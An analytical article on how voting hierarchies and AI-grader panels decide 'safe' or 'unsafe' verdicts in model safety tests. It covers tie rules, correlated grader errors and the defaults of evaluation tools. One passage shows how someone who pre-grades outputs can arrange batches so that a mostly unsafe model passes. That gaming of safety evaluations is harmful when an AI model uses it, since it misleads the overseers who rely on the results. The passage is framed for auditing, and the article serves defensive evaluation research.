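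When 27 outputs are grouped in threes over three levels, "unsafe" can win with as few as 8 of them. It needs two of the three votes at the top level, two of the three votes behind each of those, and two of the three outputs behind each of those, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With N levels, the minimum is 2^N out of 3^N. For any odd group size r, Galam's formula gives a minimum of ((r + 1)/2)^N out of r^N.

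| Levels of threes | Votes at the bottom | Fewest that can win | Share | Chance that random placement of that many votes wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 44% | 21% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 30% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20% | less than 1 in 2 billion |

With two levels, the winning side always needs more than a quarter of the votes, however large the groups. Adding levels can make the required share as small as one likes, and Bartholdi and colleagues proved that groups of three reduce it the most among hierarchies with equal groups at each level. Unequal groups can distort the result much more. In their example, 1,000 voters form one group of 998 and two groups of one, and the two single voters outvote everyone else. A tester who makes each category of harm a separate batch, however few outputs it contains, creates the same kind of imbalance.

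The same arithmetic can also produce a "safe" verdict. A model can pass with 19 unsafe outputs out of 27 if someone arranges them so that nine fill one of the three top-level branches and five go in each of the other two. In each of those two branches, one batch has three unsafe outputs and the other two batches have one each. Both branches then return "safe" by two batches to one, and the final vote is "safe" by two branches to one. Politicians who draw electoral districts use the same method when they pack their opponents' supporters into a few districts.

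Anyone who grades the outputs before forming the batches can do this. A developer who knows which kinds of prompt the model handles badly could partly achieve the same effect without seeing any verdicts, by putting those prompts together. It can also happen unintentionally. If outputs are batched by subject and all the failures concern one subject, nine unsafe outputs may account for only one of the three top-level votes.

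Böttcher and Kernell suggest that this kind of manipulation may be easiest when the number of groups is close to the group size. With 81 voters, a candidate needs 41 votes to win a flat majority vote, but can win with 28 if the voters are split into three groups of 27, and with 25 if they are split into nine groups of nine.

Galam considers such an arrangement impossible to detect because there are more than 14 million minimal ones for 81 votes. That is a reasonable worry about a political organisation in which nobody knows who belongs to the lobby, but it is less convincing for a test whose bottom-level verdicts are on file. An auditor can compare the result with the flat count, then sort the same outputs into batches at random a few thousand times. If eight unsafe outputs have failed a model and only one random sorting in a thousand gives the same result, the original batches need explaining.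 Assigning outputs to batches at random before grading prevents anyone from choosing the batches, although the chance reversals in the earlier table can still occur.

### Any quota between one vote and unanimity has one tipping point

Repeated voting also pushes shares towards 0% or 100%, and this effect requires neither ties nor majorities. Suppose a group of n returns "unsafe" when at least k of its members vote "unsafe". If k = 1, a single vote is enough, so repeated voting drives every share above 0% up to 100%. If k = n, the group must be unanimous, so every share below 100% falls to 0%. For every k in between, repeated voting moves shares away from exactly one tipping point. In groups of four, this point is 23% for k = 2 and 77% for k = 3.

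The proof uses an inequality from Moore and Shannon (1956), *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*. Birnbaum and Esary (1965), in *Some Inequalities for Reliability Functions*, state it for every system in which one more working part never does harm, and a group with a quota is a system of this kind:

h′(u) ≥ h(u)(1 − h(u)) / (u(1 − u)).

At a tipping point h(u) = u, so the right-hand side is 1. For groups of two or more the inequality is strict, so h is steeper than the diagonal wherever the two meet. It can therefore cross the diagonal only from below, and it can do so at most once, because a second crossing from below would require a crossing from above in between. If k lies strictly between 1 and n, h must cross the diagonal. For very small u, k unsafe votes rarely occur in the same group, so h(u) is below u. Near u = 1, the same reasoning applied to safe votes shows that h(u)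 is above u.

The inequality has a short proof for quotas. Let S be the number of unsafe votes, and let V be 1 if the verdict is "unsafe" and 0 otherwise. Birnbaum and Esary use the identity u(1 − u)h′(u) = cov(V, S), where cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The variance of V is h(1 − h), so the inequality reduces to cov(V, S − V) ≥ 0. Under a quota, one more unsafe vote raises S by 1 and V by either 0 or 1, so neither V nor S − V falls as S rises. Their covariance therefore cannot be negative.

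The tipping point is generally not the share written into the rule, as these examples show.

| Votes needed for "unsafe" | Share written into the rule | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 13% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 87% |
| 3 of 9 | 33% | 16% |
| 5 of 9 | 56% | 50% |
| 7 of 9 | 78% | 84% |

If a tester fails a batch when at least three of its nine outputs are unsafe, and uses the same rule at each higher level, then with enough levels the model fails at any unsafe rate above 16%, not the rate of about one third that the tester might expect.

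### Why engineers want this push

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) proposed a way to build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail. His design replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal. To correct wires that go wrong, a "restoring organ" sends random triples through devices that return the majority of three inputs. If a fraction u of the wires carries a pulse before this step, about 3u² − 2u³ do afterward, which is the map for groups of three. If 10% of the wires carry stray pulses, about 2.8% do after one step and 0.2% after two.

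Moore and Shannon worked with relays, switches that should close when a current is on and stay open when it is off. They showed that enough relays, arranged correctly, make a circuit as reliable as desired, however unreliable the individual relays are. This is possible because the designer can choose a circuit with a tipping point other than one half. A relay that closes 30% of the time when it should, and 10% of the time when it shouldn't, is still usable if the tipping point lies between 10% and 30%.

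The same method works for a panel of 125 independent graders judging one output. Suppose each grader flags an unsafe output 30% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A majority vote would call almost everything safe. Three levels of voting with a "2 of 5" quota, which has a tipping point of 13%, flag 99% of unsafe outputs and 3% of safe ones. A single vote with a quota of 23 out of 125 brings both error rates well below 1%, so voting in levels is less accurate here as well.

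Whether voting helps depends on where the tipping point is, though. In a 1962 analysis of computers built in triplicate, Lyons and Vanderkulk note that voting among three copies does not help if each copy works less than half the time. The improvement is large when the copies are reliable. If each copy fails 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

In a circuit, the correct signal is either on or off, so a bundle with 10% of its wires active contains errors, and voting is meant to remove them. The same is true of a panel. In a batch, however, 10% can be the accurate figure, and pushing it towards zero then removes information that the tester wanted.

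### Which effects favour a label

When every group is odd and decides by majority, swapping all the bottom-level labels reverses the final verdict. Lost margins and amplification therefore cannot inherently favour "safe" or "unsafe". Three levels of voting in groups of three fail a model with u = 0.4 in 19.7% of gradings and pass a model with u = 0.6 just as often. Because margins are lost, the verdict is wrong more often than under a flat majority vote, though amplification still makes it more certain than judging a single output.

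Sorting outputs into batches at random favours neither label, but a person who chooses the batches can favour either one. A quota other than half favours one label at every level, however the outputs are sorted, and also makes the batches easier to arrange in that label's favour. With three levels of voting in batches of three, either label can win with 8 votes out of 27. With three levels in batches of four and ties counted as unsafe, 8 well-placed unsafe outputs out of 64 can fail the model, while a pass requires at least 27 safe ones.

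## What happens when votes are correlated or noisy?

The drift described so far depends on five assumptions: votes are independent, votes are grouped at random, all groups are the same size, every level uses the same tie rule, and there are many levels.

The maps already show what happens when the last three fail. Odd-sized groups dilute the tie rule's effect, and with only a few levels, either label can win across a wide range of shares. Varying the tie rule between levels removes most of its effect. Suppose groups of four send ties to "unsafe" at the bottom level, to "safe" at the next, and keep alternating. The tipping point for "unsafe" is then 43%, so the label favored at the bottom level keeps a small advantage. The tipping point would be 23% if all ties went to "unsafe" and 77% if they all went to "safe".

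Independence and random grouping need more attention, because AI graders often make the same mistakes and testers may batch outputs by subject.

### When the number of unsafe outputs is fixed

The formula behind the earlier table of 27 outputs comes from Lanchier and Taylor, who fix the number of unsafe votes and place them at random. This makes the votes slightly dependent, because a batch with many unsafe outputs leaves fewer for the others. The formula works down from the top, counting the arrangements at each level that produce a given arrangement one level up.

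They found that the winner switches more sharply from one label to the other than in Galam's version, where the number of unsafe votes varies by chance. The difference is largest in small populations. The table shows this for 16 outputs in four batches of four, with ties counted as unsafe at both levels.

| Unsafe outputs | "Unsafe" verdict if exactly this many of the 16 are unsafe | "Unsafe" verdict if each output is unsafe with the same probability |
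|---|---|---|
| 3 of 16 | 0% | 13% |
| 4 of 16 | 12% | 28% |
| 5 of 16 | 46% | 47% |
| 6 of 16 | 85% | 66% |
| 7 of 16 | 98% | 81% |
| 8 of 16 | 100% | 91% |

The middle column applies to a sample already graded, and the last column to a model whose next sample is unknown. The tie rule's bias appears in both. With six unsafe outputs out of 16, a flat majority always returns "safe", but 85% of random sortings return "unsafe".

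### Debates with and without reshuffling

Lanchier and Taylor also studied debates in which one random group meets at a time and all its members adopt the majority opinion. For groups of four, the opinion that loses ties again has a tipping point of 76.8%, although the calculation is different. If that opinion starts clearly below the tipping point, its chance of winning shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

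With groups of three, an opinion held by x of N people wins with the probability of getting at most x − 2 heads in N − 3 tosses of a fair coin. For 11 supporters among 27 people, the probability is 15%, compared with 9% in the hierarchy of threes.

In a debate, people who have just talked share an opinion, so their votes would be correlated if they met again. Galam (2026) points out in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics* that reshuffling everyone before each round makes the votes independent again, so the map is exact. A hierarchy needs no reshuffling, because groups on the same level share no members.

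Lanchier and Neufer (2013), in *Stochastic dynamics on hypergraphs and the spatial majority rule model*, studied the case without reshuffling. They placed people on an infinite grid and let overlapping blocks of neighbours debate. When the blocks have an even number of people along each side, the opinion that wins ties takes over. They proved this in one dimension and conjectured it for all dimensions. The opinion needs only infinitely many blocks in which it has a majority, and a random start provides these at any share above zero, so it doesn't need to start with 23% of the population.

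To see why, suppose two camps meet at a border on a line, and people debate in blocks of four. A block that straddles the border 3–1 moves it one place in one direction, and a block that straddles it 1–3 moves it one place back, so these moves cancel on average. A 2–2 block always moves the border two places in favour of the opinion that wins ties, so that opinion keeps spreading. Blocks of odd size cannot tie, so they don't push the border either way on average. For these blocks, Lanchier and Neufer proved that in one dimension each opinion forms clusters that keep growing.

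Grading hierarchies don't use overlapping groups, so this result does not apply to them directly. But it shows that dependence between votes does not necessarily weaken a tie rule, and can even remove the threshold that protects the other label.

Lanchier and Taylor also replaced majority voting with a proportional rule, under which a group adopts an opinion with a probability equal to that opinion's share of the group. An opinion's chance of winning the whole debate then equals its initial share, whatever the group size, because no meeting changes its expected number of supporters. (On an infinite grid, the two opinions coexist in three or more dimensions but form growing clusters in one or two.)

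Under the same rule, each group in a hierarchy passes up one of its votes at random, so the final verdict is a single random vote from the bottom level. This removes the tie bias, but it also removes the benefit of collecting many votes. A model with an unsafe rate of 40% fails 40% of the time, however many outputs the tester grades.

### Verdicts flipped after each vote

Galam's models of debate include contrarians, who vote like everyone else but then switch to the opposite of their group's majority. They do this on purpose, and Galam distinguishes them from random noise. The same mathematics, however, also describes a hierarchy in which a group's verdict sometimes reaches the next level with the wrong label by accident. If this happens with probability x after every vote, the map for groups of three becomes

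u' = (1 − 2x)(3u² − 2u³) + x.

To see what the flips do, write u = 1/2 + d, so that d is the lead of "unsafe" over an even split. The map is then

d' = (1 − 2x)(3d/2 − 2d³).

When d is small, the cubic term hardly matters, and each level multiplies the lead by 1.5(1 − 2x). This factor exceeds 1 only if x is below 1/6. Repeated voting then drives the probability of an "unsafe" verdict towards one of two values,

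1/2 ± 1/2 × √((1 − 6x)/(1 − 2x)),

depending on which label starts ahead. At x = 10% they are 15% and 85%, so noise prevents certainty but the initial majority still tends to win. When x is above 1/6 (and below one half), every lead shrinks and the final verdict tends towards a coin toss.

Verdicts can take many levels to approach a coin toss. When x = 20%, a model with a 5% unsafe rate receives an "unsafe" verdict 20% of the time after one level, 30% after three and 42% after ten.

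Engineers found the same threshold in work on computers built from unreliable parts. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, reviews results on formulas, circuits in which each gate passes its output to only one other gate. A voting hierarchy has this shape. For gates with an odd number k of inputs, Evans and Schulman proved that the highest tolerable failure rate is

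1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. This gives 1/6 for three inputs, 23% for five and 30% for nine. At or above the threshold, no design that uses such gates can compute every function reliably, so replacing majority voting with another three-input rule would not help in general. Von Neumann's original construction was guaranteed to work only with failure rates below 0.73%. Even numbers of inputs proved harder to analyse, and Unger suggests a reason that also explains ties: an even-sized majority gate cannot return each answer for exactly half of its possible inputs.

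Flips can also favour one label. *Asymmetric Contrarians in Opinion Dynamics* (Galam and Cheon, 2019) found that unequal rates of contrarians on the two sides remove the 50–50 outcome, even in groups of three. If, after each vote, an "unsafe" verdict has a 10% chance of turning into "safe" and a "safe" verdict has a 20% chance of turning into "unsafe", the probability of an "unsafe" verdict moves towards 87% from any starting point. A hierarchy with no ties can therefore become as biased as one with a tie rule.

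### Noise can strengthen a tie rule

Equal flip rates favour neither label, so one might expect them to soften the bias of a tie rule. Galam found that they can do the opposite. For groups of four, where k is the probability that a tie goes to "unsafe", the map is

u' = (1 − 2x)[u⁴ + 4u³(1 − u) + 6k u²(1 − u)²] + x.

If all ties go to "unsafe" and there is no noise, "unsafe" needs a starting share above 23% to win. With noise at x = 5%, it needs only about 16%. Once x passes 5.5%, the tipping point disappears and "unsafe" becomes the likelier verdict from any starting share, including zero, because flips add a few "unsafe" votes at every level and the tie rule increases their share as the levels go up.

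Removing the tipping point takes more noise when the tie rule is less one-sided. The threshold is 9% if ties go to one label 70% of the time, 11.4% at 60%, and 16.7% with a fair coin. Past the threshold, more noise brings the final probability closer to one half, but the label favored in ties remains more likely until x reaches 50%. If all ties go to "unsafe", the final probability of an "unsafe" verdict is about 90% at x = 10% and 65% at x = 30%.

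The effect is much smaller with few levels. At x = 10%, a model with no unsafe outputs fails 18% of the time after three levels. The probability of failure doesn't exceed one half until the eighth level, which would require 65,536 outputs.

Random label flips are more plausible when a person or an AI model writes the verdict at each level than when software counts the verdicts. If software does the counting, errors enter mainly at the bottom level, where graders read the outputs. The important question is then whether the graders make the same errors.

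### Nine graders worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as the correct answer.

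For each model, Kohli recorded which items it got wrong, then calculated the correlation between every two models' errors. The average was 0.39. To translate this into an effective number of graders, suppose that k graders have equally variable errors and that ρ is the average correlation between them. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times the variance for one grader. For n independent graders the factor would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

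n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For nine graders with a correlation of ρ = 0.39, the effective number of graders is 2.18. Adding more graders with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation that kept each model's error pattern but made the errors independent, the panel was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

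On two other language-inference datasets, the effective numbers were 2.35 and 2.48, and the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Mixing models from different companies helped little, since the average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them.

These were tests of language inference, not safety. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so an "error" may only mean disagreement with the most common human answer. Newer models have also come out since.

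### Newer models and safety data

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on data closer to safety grading. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.37 independent ones. The majority was right on 68% of the pairs, while the models averaged 71%. On RewardBench, a more general test, the same models averaged 92% and their majority reached 93%, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.56.

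Choosing the better of two responses is a different task from calling one response safe or unsafe. *ShallowDefend* (2026) comes closer to the second task by comparing AI graders that decide whether an attack has succeeded in getting a harmful answer from a model. The graders' verdicts were positively but only moderately correlated, and they disagreed on a substantial fraction of the answers, so ties remain possible with graders like these. However, the correlation reflects both correct judgments and shared errors.

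Other figures are hard to compare for the same reason. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 among 21 grader configurations used to check product labels, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives a limit of 1.4 to 2.0 effective graders, but calculates it from correlations between scores rather than errors, so some of the agreement may be correct.

The effective number also does not show which graders share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues created test cases in which a subgroup of graders failed together. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions became less reliable.

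### Counting dependent votes

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) represents the dependence between graders' votes with an Ising model. This kind of model comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Each grader has a number for its own tendency to vote "unsafe", and each pair of graders has a number for their tendency to vote "unsafe" together.

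If the pairwise numbers are the same for safe and unsafe outputs, the best rule is still a weighted count, with weights that correct for the dependence. If they differ, the best rule also has to consider which graders agree with each other. A method that assumes independence can then keep misgrading a fixed fraction of outputs, even with infinitely many graders who are each better than chance, because it treats a shared mistake as overwhelming evidence.

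The paper's experiment on toxic comments used six AI graders. A plain majority was right 69% of the time, a weighted majority that assumed independence 72%, and the full Ising model 79%. Kohli had less success with other ways of weighting votes, and the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one with independent graders. But those methods did not model which graders fail together, and the two studies used different tasks, so it remains uncertain how much a better way of counting votes can help in safety grading.

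### Four graders and one tie rule

Suppose four graders vote on outputs that are all safe but look alarming, and each grader wrongly calls 40% of them unsafe. Every "unsafe" vote is then an error, so the correlation between votes is the correlation between errors. Suppose that correlation is 0.39.

A beta-binomial model gives an answer. It assigns each output its own probability of an "unsafe" vote, so almost every grader flags some outputs and hardly any grader flags others. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α = us and β = (1 − u)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. Once an output has its probability, the graders vote independently. The chance of a 2–2 split is

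6α(α + 1)β(β + 1) / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)(s + 3)].

When u = 0.4 and ρ = 0.39, the chance of a tie is 17% (s = 1.56, α = 0.63, β = 0.94).

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the beta-binomial model against real votes by having the same AI model judge an item several times and taking the majority. A formula that assumed independent votes typically missed the observed accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while the beta-binomial model was never off by more than 2. This supports the beta-binomial model for repeated votes by one grader, but is weaker evidence for panels of different graders.

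| "Unsafe" votes out of four | Independent graders | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 32% |
| 1 | 35% | 21% |
| 2 | 35% | 17% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% |

Graders whose votes are correlated agree more often, so ties fall from 35% to 17%. The tie rule matters only in a tie, so the gap between the two rules' error rates narrows by the same amount. With independent graders, the panel wrongly returns "unsafe" 18% of the time if ties go to "safe" and 52% if they go to "unsafe". With correlated graders, the figures are 30% and 47%.

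Both figures move towards 40%, the error rate of a single grader. If the correlation were perfect, all the panel's members would vote the same way and no tie rule would matter. Repeated votes by the same model come close to this. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between such votes. At 0.97, fewer than 1% of four-vote panels would tie in this example.

Although the gap is narrower, correlation raises the error rate from 18% to 30% if ties go to "safe". Even an infinitely large panel with a correlation of 0.39 would wrongly flag about 37% of these outputs, whereas one with independent errors would flag none.

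Correlation within panels also does little to stop the drift at higher levels. Suppose a tester gives 16 of these outputs to panels of four, sorts the panel verdicts at random into four batches of four, and combines the four batch verdicts. The panel verdicts are treated as independent because they concern different outputs. After three levels, the model fails 87% of the time if ties go to "unsafe" and 0.2% if they go to "safe". With independent graders, the figures are 93% and 0.003%. Halving the number of ties at the bottom barely changes the outcome because the tie rule still applies at the two levels above.

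If outputs about the same subject tend to be safe or unsafe together, batches of them tie less often, for the same reason that correlated panels do. Assigning outputs to batches at random removes most of this correlation, so ties become more common again.

Random sorting cannot remove a mistake that all graders share. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies a version of this problem in fact-checking, where several AI graders miss the same false claim and produce a false consensus. Suppose that four graders all miss the same half of a model's unsafe outputs and never flag a safe one. Their votes never tie, and they measure a 40% unsafe rate as 20%. With three levels of batches of four and ties counted as unsafe, the model fails 11% of the time, compared with 93% if the graders were accurate.

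## How do evaluation tools break ties, and how often do graders tie?

Three current tools for testing AI systems handle an even split among graders differently. Inspect, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), leaves the output without a verdict. MLflow, an open-source toolkit for building and monitoring AI applications, picks whichever label comes first in the alphabet. Microsoft's Vally averages the graders' scores. The same votes can therefore produce different unsafe rates in different tools.

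### Inspect: from list order to a strict majority

Inspect's built-in graders are AI models that mark an output C for "correct" or I for "incorrect", and the tester decides what "correct" means. In UK AISI's *Model Grading*, for example, a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) counts a response as correct if it challenges a user's false belief. In a safety test, C can mean "safe".

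Until the end of August 2026, Inspect chose the most common grade and broke ties by the order in which the tester had listed the graders. Version 0.3.262, released on 2 September, changed this rule (UK AISI, *Changelog*, 2026). A grade now wins only if more than half the panel returns it. Otherwise, Inspect leaves the output unscored and omits it from the model's score. This can happen after an even split, after a three-way split (testers can allow a third grade for partial credit), or when an unreadable grade leaves the other votes tied.

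The old rule let the first grader on the list break ties. With two graders, every disagreement was a tie, so the second grader could never change a verdict.

Such a rule doesn't specify a label, but in practice it favours one if the grader with the casting vote leans one way. Suppose four graders judge an ambiguous output independently. Three of them each call it unsafe 50% of the time, and the fourth, who is more lenient, does so 20% of the time. The panel ties on 37.5% of such outputs. If the lenient grader is first on the list, 80% of those ties become "safe". If any of the others is first, only 40% do. The tester can therefore change the results by reordering what looks like a plain list of names in the code.

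Testers can restore the old behaviour by choosing `mode`. Some may do so without meaning to, because UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* still uses `mode` in its example, which shows roughly how the built-in graders combine several models. The page also describes `collect`, which keeps every grader's value instead of reducing them to one.

Inspect also has a `cascade` function, which runs graders one after another and by default stops at the first that returns "correct". If "correct" means "safe", one "safe" verdict passes an output, even if every other grader would call it unsafe. The function is meant to run a cheap, exact check before an expensive grader, and UK AISI warns against using early stages that are prone to false positives. With ordinary safety graders, it is far more lenient than a majority vote.

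### MLflow: alphabetical order

MLflow returns the label that the most graders chose, and if labels tie, it returns the alphabetically first. In a tie, "False" therefore beats "True", "no" beats "yes", and "safe" beats "unsafe". According to a comment in the source code, the rule is meant to make the result deterministic. It does, because the same votes always produce the same verdict, whatever order the graders are in.

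Breaking ties alphabetically picks "no" over "yes", so the effect on safety depends on how the tester phrases the question. Suppose that four graders judge each output, that a majority finds 15% of the outputs unsafe, and that the panel ties on another 10%. If the question is "Is this output safe?", every tie becomes "no", and the unsafe rate is 25%. If the question is "Is this output harmful?" and the graders hold the same opinions, every tie again becomes "no", but the unsafe rate is 15%.

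| What the graders are asked | Possible answers | Answer after a tie | What it means for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this output safe? | yes, no | no | Unsafe |
| Is this output harmful? | yes, no | no | Safe |
| Label this output | safe, unsafe | safe | Safe |
| Label this output | harmless, harmful | harmful | Unsafe |
| Does this output pass? | pass, fail | fail | Unsafe |

Each verdict comes with a short explanation that includes the vote counts, so a reader can see that two graders answered "yes" and two answered "no", but a program that reads only the verdict cannot detect the tie.

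Numbers cause another problem because the function sorts them as text. If two graders rate an output's harm as 9 and two rate it as 10, the function returns 10, since "10" comes before "9" in text order. In a tie between 8 and 9, it returns 8. The comment in the code warns against using the function for numeric scores and recommends the mean, minimum or maximum instead.

MLflow also offers two functions that avoid the wording problem. One returns "true" only if all graders answer yes, and the other returns "true" if any grader does. Requiring every grader to call an output safe is the same rule as failing it when any grader calls it harmful. The tester then has to choose a quota explicitly, though unanimity is much stricter than a majority.

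### Vally: the mean score

Microsoft's *Grader* describes a panel that by default averages its graders' scores, which run from 0 to 1, and passes an output if the average reaches a threshold. A tester can ask for a majority vote instead. Each grader then passes or fails the output, and the panel adopts the verdict given by more than half of them. If the graders split evenly, the panel uses the mean score.

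This fallback uses the size of each score, which the votes leave out. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Four graders with scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 split evenly, but their mean is 0.6, so the output passes. Scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 also split evenly, but their mean is 0.45, so the output fails. The side whose scores are further from the threshold on average wins the tie, which seems a better basis than list order or alphabetical order.

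With yes-or-no grades, every pass scores 1 and every fail scores 0, so the mean of an even split is exactly 0.5. An output passes if its score is at least as high as the threshold, which is 0.5 by default, so ties pass. If the tester raises the threshold to 0.6, as one of Microsoft's examples does, every tie fails. No individual yes-or-no verdict changes, so for these panels the threshold is purely a tie rule.

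### How an odd panel ends up with an even number of votes

A panel with an odd number of graders can still tie when one of them returns no usable verdict. Microsoft lists rate limits, timeouts and malformed answers among the possible failures. A grader may also refuse to read harmful material.

Stricter software treats more answers as unreadable. Before version 0.3.262, Inspect accepted the malformed grade "CI" as "correct", although it contains the letters for both grades. In effect, Inspect was breaking a tie within a single grader's answer. It now leaves such a verdict unscored. Since version 0.3.259, released on 16 August 2026, it has also left a verdict unscored when the grader ends with a letter that the instructions didn't offer. Previously, it could use a grade that the grader had mentioned earlier in its reasoning. Inspect asks each grader only once, so an unreadable verdict remains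 missing.

How often votes are missing depends heavily on the grader. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small language models as graders of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Each configuration produced 64,824 judgments. The share of readable verdicts ranged from 94.0% to 100%, and exceeded 99.8% for all the top graders. The lowest figure came from a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to answer within ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Models that always reason before answering could not take part under that limit, because they used up the tokens before reaching a verdict.

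Suppose three graders each independently fail to return a readable verdict 1% of the time. Exactly one vote is then missing on 2.9% of outputs. The remaining two graders disagree at most half the time if they vote independently with the same chance of saying "unsafe", so at most about 1.5% of outputs end in a tie. If each grader fails 5% of the time, the limit is 6.8%. Using a larger odd panel doesn't reduce this risk. On outputs where each grader is equally likely to say "safe" or "unsafe", a 1% failure rate leads to ties 1.8% of the time with five graders and 2.3% with nine, because a larger panel is more likely to lose a vote.

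The tools handle a missing vote differently. Inspect bases the majority on the original panel size, so if one of three graders returns nothing, the other two must still agree. Vally drops the failed grader and lets the others decide, even if only one remains. The panel fails outright, with a score of 0, only if every grader fails. MLflow raises an error if any vote is missing, to prevent an incomplete panel from producing a misleading verdict.

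The last column of this table shows how each rule handles the same case, in which the first grader labels an output safe, the second labels it unsafe, and the third returns nothing.

| Rule | Even split | Missing vote | One "safe", one "unsafe", one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, current default | No verdict | The required number of votes stays the same | No verdict |
| Inspect, `mode` | List order decides | The other votes decide | Safe |
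| MLflow, majority vote | Alphabetical order decides | Error | Error |
| Vally, majority vote with yes-or-no grades and default threshold | Pass | The other votes decide | Pass |

If the third grader would have voted "unsafe", the full panel would have failed the output by two votes to one. A technical fault turns that failure into a pass under two of the four rules. A fault can also turn a pass into a failure under `mode` if the grader who calls the output unsafe comes first on the list.

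MLflow's approach is the most cautious, but it also loses the most verdicts. With nine graders who each fail 1% of the time, at least one vote is missing on 8.6% of outputs, and MLflow gives no verdict on any of them, even though most would still have had a clear majority. Inspect loses verdicts only on outputs where the remaining votes fall short of a majority of the full panel.

All these calculations assume that votes go missing at random, which may not be true in safety grading. According to the UK AISI changelog, some requests to OpenAI's models end in a content-filter stop because of the company's policy on biological risk. A similar filter could stop a grader that has to read dangerous biological instructions. Votes would then go missing most often on the outputs that most deserve an "unsafe" verdict, and a rule that counts only the remaining votes would rely on graders whose providers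 did not block the material.

### The rules that researchers choose

Researchers who write their own grading code have used other rules. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used three open-weight graders to test a method for restoring safety to models that other developers have retrained. When no label had a majority, they used the label from the largest grader, Qwen3.5-27B. The other two had eight and four billion parameters. This rule also gives one grader a casting vote, but choosing that grader by size is easier to justify than choosing it by list order, since a larger model is often a better grader.

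The largest grader may favor one label over the other. When Han and Takahashi recalculated their results with one grader at a time, the method sometimes switched between improving safety and worsening it. They therefore preferred the panel's majority to any single grader. They also rejected a more optimistic rule under which any one vote was enough.

Laddha and colleagues added a third label, "Undefined", which their panels of three return when there is a tie. The right answer is always either "correct" or "incorrect", so an undefined verdict counts as a mistake when they calculate accuracy. The rule treats both labels alike and makes sense for measuring graders, but a safety tester would still have to decide what to do with a model some of whose outputs were graded "Undefined".

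Another option is to record the tie as half a vote. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for converting complex documents into web pages, includes a test with two levels of voting. Each of three AI judges compares the same two results four times, and its verdict counts only if at least three of the four answers agree. Two of the three judges must then agree. If they do not, the comparison stays in the total and counts as a 50% probability for either side. The benchmark separately records how many comparisons the judges resolved, and only panels that resolved at least 75% were eligible. The bottom level of this hierarchy has an even number of votes and can tie, but unlike Galam's hierarchy, it passes no default label upwards when it does.

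Kohli broke ties by hashing the item's position in the dataset together with the sequence of votes. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random. Like a coin flip, it favours no label on average, but the same input always gives the same result. Changing the order of the graders can change the result, but nobody can predict how without running the code. Kohli used a similar method to replace each unreadable answer with a random label. Unreadable answers made up under 0.1% of all judgments, and three quarters of them came from one model, Llama 4 Maverick.

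The human labels in that study also had ties. On 28 of the 3,000 pairs, the top two labels received equal votes, for example 49 each with 2 for the third. ChaosNLI, the dataset that researchers use to decide which graders are right, still assigned a "correct" answer to these pairs. Its code returned whichever tied label it had counted first, which Kohli describes as an undocumented artefact rather than a deliberate choice. Switching all 28 to the other label changed the panel's measured accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

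Few researchers compare tie rules directly. *JudgeBlender* (2024) did so for AI judges that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. It tried picking one of the tied scores at random, taking the highest, taking the lowest, and averaging them. If two judges give a passage 0 and two give it 3, taking the lowest returns 0 ("irrelevant"), taking the highest returns 3 ("perfectly relevant"), a random pick returns either one, and averaging returns 1.5, which no judge gave.

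*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) deliberately favors rejection. Its panel of AI judges accepts a piece of database code only if all members vote to accept it, on the grounds that accepting faulty code does more harm than rejecting good code. The equivalent rule in safety grading would label every split "unsafe", including 3–1 votes for "safe". Han and Takahashi's rules, by contrast, settle ties without choosing a label in advance, so the direction of any bias depends on the tendencies of the largest grader.

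### How often panels split

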